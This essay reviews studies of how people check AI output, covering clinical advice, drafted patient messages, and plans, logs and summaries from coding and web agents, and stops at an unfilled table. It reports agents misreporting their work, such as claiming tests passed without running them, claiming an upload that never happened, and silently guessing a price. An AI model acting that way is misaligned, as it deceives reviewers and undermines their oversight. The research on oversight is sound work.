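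*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested paying people to solve a problem themselves instead of accepting an AI's suggestion. On problems where people did better than the AI, a flat bonus reduced the share of suggestions they accepted without trying the problem first, from 22% to 15%. But on problems where the AI did better, the share fell from 73% to 30%, so people often gave up good advice. Some admitted solving problems just for the money, even when they agreed with the AI.

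A second version tied the bonus to how useful a person's own effort was likely to be on each problem. Acceptance then fell to 13% on problems where people did better than the AI, but only to 52% on those where the AI did better. A similar scheme for agent oversight would pay more for checking the actions most likely to be faulty, but it would need software that can identify them.

Awarding points for the faults themselves avoids that problem, provided someone confirms that each one is real. The designer still has to decide how many points to deduct for a false alarm, because a reviewer who cares only about points will set her threshold by how many she could gain or lose, just as the example reviewer in the first section set hers by the consequences of her mistakes.

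## Seeing the machine's answer before judging

Paying people to try a problem before they accept an AI's suggestion is one way to get their independent judgement. An interface can also withhold the suggestion until the person has answered. Most of the evidence on whether this helps comes from clinical decision support, software that suggests diagnoses or treatments to doctors.

### Four ways to order advice and judgement

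Suppose a mother writes to her son's doctor that he has been vomiting since yesterday, is very thirsty and keeps going to the toilet. An AI system suggests a stomach bug. That explains the vomiting but not the other symptoms, and the three together could mean diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can be fatal.

If the doctor sees the advice first, she reads the message with a stomach bug already in mind and looks for signs that fit. The vomiting fits, so she may stop looking. Psychologists call this anchoring. People adjust the first answer they see instead of starting afresh, so their judgements stay too close to it.

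If the reviewer has to judge first, she has no AI answer to confirm and must account for all three symptoms herself. She can change her mind after seeing the AI's suggestion. But she can also anchor on her own answer, and then she will reject correct suggestions when she is wrong.

If a doctor sees the AI's advice only on request, she will probably ask for it when she feels unsure. When she is confident but wrong, she never sees the suggestion that would have corrected her. If she asks straight away, she still sees the advice before forming her own judgment.

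The software can wait until the doctor has decided and interrupt only if its answer differs from hers. Drug alerts already work roughly like this. The doctor has less to read, and when she is interrupted, she knows that at least one of the two answers is wrong. However, no interruption means that the answers match, which may reassure her even when both have missed the diabetes.

### Wrong ratings on mammograms

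A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed how much a wrong suggestion can sway trained readers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They also saw a suggested rating for each one, which they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

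| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The table probably overstates how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because it compares them with right suggestions, which may have helped people, rather than with no suggestions.

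*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller study that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Sometimes the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 unaided readings, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark on the screen. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, this is weak evidence that AI errors don't influence experts, especially since they did influence experts in the mammogram experiment.

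### Does deciding first make a difference?

Neither study varied whether reviewers saw the AI's answers before or after giving their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) did, with 19 veterinary radiologists who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's and could revise. The AI gave a percentage for each finding, and the screen added a red triangle if it was 60% or more.

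The triangle shows the anchoring most clearly. Radiologists who saw the advice first reported 48% of the findings that the AI rated just above the 60% line and only 20% of those just below it. A rating of 61% is hardly better evidence than one of 59%, so much of that gap must come from the triangle. Radiologists who decided first reported 40% and 25%. They rarely changed their answers after seeing the advice, so their smaller gap probably reflects real differences between the findings.

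Deciding first also made people slightly readier to overrule the machine, whether or not it was right. On findings where experts usually agree, these are the shares of the AI's answers that the radiologists rejected:

| | AI's wrong answers rejected | AI's right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 62% | 4% |
| Own judgement first | 66% | 6% |

If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, d′ is about 2 in both rows. These radiologists seem to have become more willing to disagree with the AI without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

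Anchoring was much weaker on findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67% of the advice-first group and 65% of the others reported it, compared with 76% and 65% for less urgent findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the urgent ones. They made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating.

A bigger surprise was how little use the second group made of the advice. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept about 95% of those that differed from the AI's. Many of these should have changed. Each answer was a yes or a no, so whenever the radiologist and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed on 11% of findings in the end, and the AI was right on 94% of findings overall while the radiologists were right on 90%. For those figures to fit together, the AI must have been right in about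 two-thirds of the disagreements. (The "right" answer was the majority view of at least ten other radiologists, who often differed among themselves.)

An interface that shows the AI's advice only when it disagrees with the radiologist can't catch errors they both make. The radiologists and the AI were both wrong on about 2.5% of findings, which accounted for a quarter of all the radiologists' errors, and this design would have flagged none of them. Fogliato and colleagues mention the design for future studies but didn't test it.

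### Faulty advice from a language model

Doctors who consult a chatbot usually get its advice on request. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this arrangement, run in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to check their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

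Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the faulty set. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the faulty-set group. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for leading diagnosis. These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on those was about 28 points.

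So the training and the freedom to ignore the advice didn't protect these doctors, though the doctors might have done even worse without either. Both groups were offered the model's recommendations, so the trial can't separate the harm of being misled from the loss of correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. It reports that wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below that baseline.

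A doctor who decides first can also make the model's advice worse by telling it what she thinks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published cases to eight models in 21 configurations. They presented each case alone, and then with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to analyze the case independently. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by nearly 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters had judged potentially fatal.

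If a model sees a doctor's mistaken answer and repeats it, she may take that as confirmation. The software can prevent this by getting the model's answer before showing it hers. If the model has to see her reasoning, telling it that she is unsure seems to help. When Lopez and colleagues tried this with three newer models, it restored the accuracy lost to misleading input.

### Drafted replies to patients

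Some software drafts the doctor's whole reply to a patient rather than only suggesting a diagnosis. She then edits a finished text, so she may check whether it reads well instead of considering what the patient needs.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment in which 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

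PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* found that 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients. At least 13 doctors missed each fault, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

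Some doctors also edited a draft without catching the fault in it. At least 13 doctors missed each fault, but no more than nine sent the draft untouched, so at least four must have changed something else and left the fault in. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of careful review would be misled.

The error in the ketoacidosis draft was hard to catch because it was an omission. Everything in the draft about stomach viruses may have been true. Omissions may also be particularly hard to spot in AI-written clinical notes, according to the review *For the record*.

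The simulation was small, and because none of the doctors wrote replies from scratch, it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. More than one draft in five was faulty, and doctors might catch a smaller share if faults were rarer. But doctors at work can ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received, which limits how many faults can reach patients.

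### Making people commit, wait or ask

Psychologists call interventions that interrupt a quick decision to make the person think "cognitive forcing". An interface that gives AI advice can do this by making reviewers commit to their own answer, wait, or request the AI's suggestion before they see it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested all three methods on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but it was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait through a 30-second message that the AI was processing the image, or click a button to see the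 advice.

These are the results for picking out the ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of wrong AI suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, and the three forcing methods didn't differ significantly from one another. But on questions where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI.

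Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right, offsetting most of their gains when it was wrong. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 67% with forcing. If we again count rejecting a wrong suggestion as a hit, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 with forcing. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these people may have become slightly better at telling good advice from bad, though they remained poor at it.

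Users found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses its interface by asking customers what they prefer may pick one that is worse for catching errors. Similarly, the veterinary radiologists who had to decide first called the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its answers at once.

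Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who scored high, and from 3% to 6% among those who scored low, though the smaller rise could be chance. They warn that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups. But both groups improved about equally at picking out the ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so whether the gap widens depends on the measure used.

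The people who enjoy thinking liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the others rated both about the same. Designers who drop a forcing step because of complaints may therefore be responding mainly to complaints from the people it helps most.

### When explanations help

An explanation should help a reviewer catch errors if it makes checking an answer easier than working it out again. Suppose an AI reports that a patient is allergic to penicillin and links to the note that recorded the reaction. The doctor can check that in seconds. But if the AI calls a shadow on a mammogram suspicious because of its "irregular margins", she has to study the image again to judge the margins, so the explanation saves her little work. If she is busy, she will probably accept the AI's answer without checking.

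*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

An experiment with emergency doctors also fits, though the evidence is only one error reviewed by six doctors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from the draft removed the false entry, and only the least experienced left it in. Doctors can presumably check quickly whether a patient has had a splint, but recognising ketoacidosis behind a plausible paragraph about stomach bugs requires them to make a new diagnosis.

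The meal experiment is evidence against the view. The screen listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised next to a photograph of the plate, so anyone could have seen that it had missed, for example, the potatoes. Checking took little effort, but most people still didn't do it. One possible reply is that the rest of the explanation drew attention away from the mistake, because it dealt with the flavour and carbohydrate content of the replacements. Buçinca and colleagues think that people rarely examine each explanation and instead treat explanations as a general sign of competence. If so, making checking easy is necessary but not enough, because the reviewer also needs a reason to check.

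How hard it is to check the AI's answer can also depend on the reviewer's experience. In the aneurysm study, the AI's mark showed readers exactly where to look. That was enough for the very experienced readers, who could tell a harmless feature from an aneurysm, but the inexperienced readers mostly accepted the mark.

Explanations usually give the reasons for an answer, and in the example of the sick child, the vomiting is a good reason to suspect a stomach bug. It might be more useful to list what the answer doesn't explain, which in this case is the thirst and frequent urination. The doctor could check that list against the mother's message in a few seconds.

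### What deciding first costs

AI has saved doctors little time in diagnosis, so there has been little to lose by making them judge for themselves first. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work on written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model took 519 seconds per case and the others 565, a difference that could be chance. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 did better but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether they saw the AI's answer before or after judging, although their speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

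Drafted messages don't save much time either. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians replied about 20 seconds faster with a draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and superfluous details can add to the editing. Still, a doctor who had to write her own reply first would have no use for the draft.

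The objection about accuracy is stronger, because encouraging doctors to stick to their own first answer could make care worse if the model is much better than they are. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use the model scored 76%, only two points more than those who couldn't, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it.

Whether it does depends on how often the machine is wrong. Let e be the share of cases in which it is wrong, G the accuracy people gain on those cases by judging first, and L the accuracy they lose on the rest. Judging first raises overall accuracy only if

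e × G > (1 − e) × L

In the meal experiment, G was 19 percentage points and L about 5, so forcing raises average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. For the veterinary radiologists, G was about 4 and L about 2, so the AI would have to be wrong more than about a third of the time, but it was wrong on only 6% of findings. The objection is therefore right about average accuracy when the AI is good.

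A trial with doctors offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI assess cases independently, after which the AI wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and differed. Clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI's opinion came first and 82% accurate when it came second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The three-point difference may well be due to chance. Both orders improved on conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI working alone, as *AI Consilium* notes.

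Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, however, and a reviewer is there for the mistakes that do serious harm. If accepting a wrong answer costs K times as much as rejecting a right one, the condition becomes

e × G × K > (1 − e) × L

Suppose the machine is wrong in 1% of cases and the gains and losses are those of the meal experiment. Judging first is then worthwhile if K is above about 26. Sending a child with ketoacidosis back to bed is surely more than 26 times as bad as phoning a family whose child only has a stomach bug. Overlooking a minor finding on a dog's X-ray probably isn't. (The experiment's AI was wrong far more often than 1% of the time, and people might respond differently to one that hardly ever fails.)

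This favours asking for an independent judgement only where an error would be serious. Buçinca and colleagues likewise suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, partly because users dislike it. For patient messages, the screen could show the doctor one question before it opens the draft, such as whether the patient needs to be seen today. Answering would take a few seconds and make her read the mother's message before the AI's reply. The experiment with the 18 drafts didn't include such a question, but adding one for half the doctors would be an easy test.

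## Plans, action logs and summaries of an agent's work

A doctor can read an AI-drafted reply in a minute, but a coding agent that has worked alone for an hour may have opened dozens of files and run dozens of commands. A reviewer who followed every step would save little time by using the agent, so she has to choose which records of its work to look at, and each kind of record leaves some faults hidden.

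### What each record can reveal

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a program that calculates what each gym member owes by adding up approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's only mistake is to make the program ignore refunds too, so a member who paid $40 and got it back still has $40 on her bill.

The plan lists refunds as one of the steps, so it looks fine. The action log shows that the agent read the old code, wrote the new code and ran the tests. The tests pass because none of them includes a refund. In its summary, the agent reports that the program now handles charges, refunds and cancellations. The mistake is visible only in the changed code, and only to someone who reads the right line and remembers what a refund should do. The developer could also find it by entering a $40 charge and a $40 refund and checking whether the total is zero.

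Other mistakes are visible in other records. The log would show whether the agent had run the tests. If an agent browsing the web had searched for flats in the wrong town, a screenshot would probably show the town's name.

| Record | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A misunderstood request, a missing step | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, or departures from it |
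| Action log | A skipped test, a wrong command or search | Mistakes inside a step that looks routine |
| Screenshots | A wrong filter, date or price | Anything off the screen or between two pictures |
| Changed files | A wrong line of code | Missing code, and effects outside the files, such as a sent email |
| Test results | Faults that the tests cover | Everything else |
| Final summary | An unwanted result or a stated assumption | Steps the agent left out or misreported |

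Reviewers can miss actions even when they watch the agent live. Many products show the agent's written plan beside its browser. Eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

### Summaries, plans and logs compared

The agent writes the plan and the summary, while the software around it normally records the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs and summaries from 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median closing summary contained four claims. On average, a summary mentioned about one action in eleven.

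This probably understates how much the developers learned. The comparison is between the agent's last message and everything it did in the session, but agents sent about seven messages per session, and some of the others may have described the earlier work. Developers also wouldn't want a summary with 59 entries.

A claim is more worrying when the agent took no action to support it. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the interface should flag a claim about results when the log contains no action that could have verified it. That would catch the first agent's claim but not the mistake in the gym's bills, because the tests did run in that case.

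Agents also abandoned about 28% of the steps they had planned. This can be reasonable, since an agent may learn something that makes a step pointless, and developers were no more likely to correct the agent's code later if it had strayed further from its plan. But the more an agent strayed, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan rather than the log, in a comparison that used only broad types of action, such as reading or editing files. A reviewer may therefore find that the summary matches the plan even though the agent did something else.

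The log is usually the best evidence of what happened, provided it records who took each action. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records of agents taking an airline customer-service test. In 68% of them, the list of the agent's actions included some that the grading software had performed. In 58 records, the list contained the complete correct sequence of actions even though the agent had used no tools.

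Logs often contain enough information to expose a mistake. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained information that contradicted the agent's error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A human reviewer could in principle do better, but she has to find the contradiction first. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 logs of web-browsing agents and judged that only about three steps in twelve helped to check the answer. The others were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

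Even people who read a log closely can disagree about which steps are faulty. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators marked the faulty steps in long logs and had to give evidence for each one. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington tried to make an agent's work easier to check than it is from a long log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental interface for supervising an agent that browses the web. The interface shows the agent's plan, a written account of each step, screenshots and a final answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

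In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. The agent had to add a pizza to an online order, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical errors, the final result was wrong in one of nine for the pizza task, five of ten for the recipe task and ten of twelve for the aquarium task.

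The mistakes were small but changed the answer. Six times, the agent couldn't find the aquarium's youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent reported adding three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

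These failures depend on both the person and the agent, so they don't show what share of errors the reviewers caught. Some people also noticed a fault and accepted it, including one who was content with five of the six tuna recipes.

The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" version explained the answer in a paragraph that linked key phrases to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family wanted no guest passes. Participants judged three answers with each design, two of which were wrong.

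| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a box labelled "find youth price" looks just as sensible whether the agent found the price or guessed it, whereas a list of assumptions can include the guess.

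The ranking of the designs is less certain than this explanation suggests. Each design had its own three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. Even with equally hard tasks, a gap of six answers out of 23 could be due to chance. The specification also took over two minutes longer per answer than the others, and people using it went back to the full log more often, so they may have caught more errors because they looked longer.

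### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full log. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant step and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it unresolved. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

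Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary log and 77% with the new interface. The published averages also allow one to work out how many answers of each kind people got right:

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
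| Confidence when missing a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The hit rate was 54% with both interfaces, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People using the ordinary log were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, but this difference disappeared with the new interface.

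Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report effect sizes as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for small samples. People caught wrong answers 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface, and individual times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so g is about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow bell curves, catching a wrong answer would take less time with the new interface than with the ordinary log about two times in three.

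The effect on accuracy was 0.18, and the effect on confidence when people missed an error was 0.85. With 12 participants, all of these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 41-second saving runs from a very large saving to a slight delay. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have reduced accuracy moderately or improved it a lot. The interval for the rise in confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats each answer as independent even though the same people gave several.

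The extra confidence could have come from the checklists, which the researchers wrote by hand to follow the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. A real system that builds its checklist from the agent's log could have the same problem. The study may have understated the interface's benefit, because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves, which works equally well with either interface.

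Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design. Their system picks out the web pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place. Ordinary links often don't restore these settings. In one task, the agent had searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the reviewer could correct the location on the page.

Fourteen people from a university each checked eight answers, four with this system and four with ordinary links. Both versions included the full log. When people reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds with the reopened pages and 168 with the links. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the reopened pages and 17 of 28 with the links, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with the reopened pages and 4.8 with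 the links.

Both designs apparently make checking faster, which is valuable, and neither study was large enough to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. But the extra confidence is a concern because, as with explanations in clinical tools, people may stop checking simply because evidence is provided.

### Trusting the plan

Professional developers often don't read the action log. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Several judged the work by its plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, including one who said, "I don't care what it does in between."

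Other developers skimmed summaries, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake. Developers also tended to trust an agent more when they knew less about the subject. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit".

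Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, which makes close monitoring less important. One still read every line in serious projects. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews show that experienced people use these shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are or how many faults they let through.

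A larger experiment suggests that reading the plan is a weak check. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking flights. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. Three of the six plans contained a flaw.

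Most people trusted the flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit them, 79% to 97% did, depending on the plan. In every group, people's trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, and being able to edit made no clear difference. The plans were convincing, He and colleagues think, because they were neatly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for.

Editing helped with one flaw. The currency plan put two exchanges into a single step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so without editing it always missed one exchange. When people could split the step, the assistant succeeded 10% to 13% of the time. But editing made all three sound plans somewhat worse on average. In the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and the assistant then worked alone. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, and some of those could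 also be good.

Even when the plan was flawless, the assistant got the result wrong in 235 of 717 cases, usually because it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. In the travel task, the plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error nobody could have found by reading the plan. Letting people correct individual actions raised success on that task from about 5% to 22%.

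The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those now in use, and the rule of one action per step was specific to the experiment. Newer agents probably make far fewer mistakes of this kind. People wouldn't necessarily be better at spotting the remaining ones, which may appear in even more convincing plans.

### Trusting the tests

The gym program comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, the earlier study of correct, visibly faulty and silently defective work from a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants completed two short programming tasks for each kind of work. The silently defective work passed the provided checks, but the instructions said these covered only basic functionality.

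Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 tasks that had a silent defect and a usable result. The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the gym's bills, but only one of 12 fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in the same room. A different set of defects could therefore have produced a much higher or lower average.

Most people did more than run the checks. In 65 of the 71 tasks they made at least one further attempt to evaluate the code. In 23 of these, however, the attempt was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised it in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. (They fixed the other two defects without such a test.)

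Participants most often missed a defect because they never produced evidence that could have revealed it. This happened in about half the tasks, and a clearer display of the test results wouldn't have helped there. An interface might do more good by listing the requirements that no test covers, such as refunds in the gym program. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests something similar but didn't test it.

Programming skill seemed to matter too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

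### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

A visible failure reminds people that the agent can be wrong. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. This might mean that a single success is enough to restore misplaced trust.

The comparison is too small to support a strong conclusion, and the 11 tasks in the second group came from just six people. The Wilson interval from the discussion of planted errors gives plausible ranges of 31% to 69% for the first group and 2% to 38% for the second, which overlap slightly. *Looks Fine to Me* reports that the difference was narrowly statistically significant, and remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but treats it as only suggestive. The paper's overall totals imply 14 fixes after a visible failure,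 one more than the two groups contain. If the missing fix belongs to the second group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

Fading attention also doesn't fully explain the pattern. People who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it 39% of the time. If a failure made people more careful and the effect then wore off, the fix rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Something else, perhaps chance or the particular people in the group, probably accounts for part of the drop.

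### Confidence is a poor guide

Participants rated their confidence out of 5 after each task. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix a silent defect. Average confidence was about 4.3 when they fixed the defect and 4.0 when they didn't, so a manager who asked reviewers how confident they were would learn very little about whether they had fixed it.

After three tasks, participants were shown which of their programs had actually worked. In the second half of the study they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, but their average confidence on those tasks stayed at about 4.1. They aimed their checks better, perhaps because of the feedback or more practice, but checked no more often.

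Two other measures, time on task and self-rated thoroughness, look more promising. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, and they rated their checking as more thorough when they had succeeded. However, some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code after they found the defect, and finding a defect may make people feel they were thorough.

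Asking a reviewer what she tested would probably be more useful than asking how confident she is. Participants fixed 26 of the 35 defects for which they had produced evidence that revealed the problem, but only two of the other 36. If a developer says she entered a charge and an equal refund, her manager has a reason to believe the refunds work, regardless of her confidence.

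## Choosing which agent actions reach a person

In the experiment with the gym program, people who fixed a hidden defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task. A developer who gave that much attention to each of 100 requests would need 18 hours a day. Most requests deserve far less, so whoever sets up the agent has to decide which ones she should see.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer whose attention runs down with use. She can examine C requests carefully, and each request after that makes her two percentage points less likely to catch a dangerous action. After n requests, her reliability is

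r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If her capacity C is 25, she catches every dangerous action among her first 25 requests. The 45th request is 20 past her capacity, so she catches 60% of dangerous actions at that point (1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6). From the 65th onwards she catches 20%.

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The simulation sent actions at or above a cutoff to the reviewer and ran the rest automatically. Dangerous actions run without review if the cutoff is too high, but if it is too low, the reviewer is exhausted by the time many of the dangerous actions reach her.

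| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
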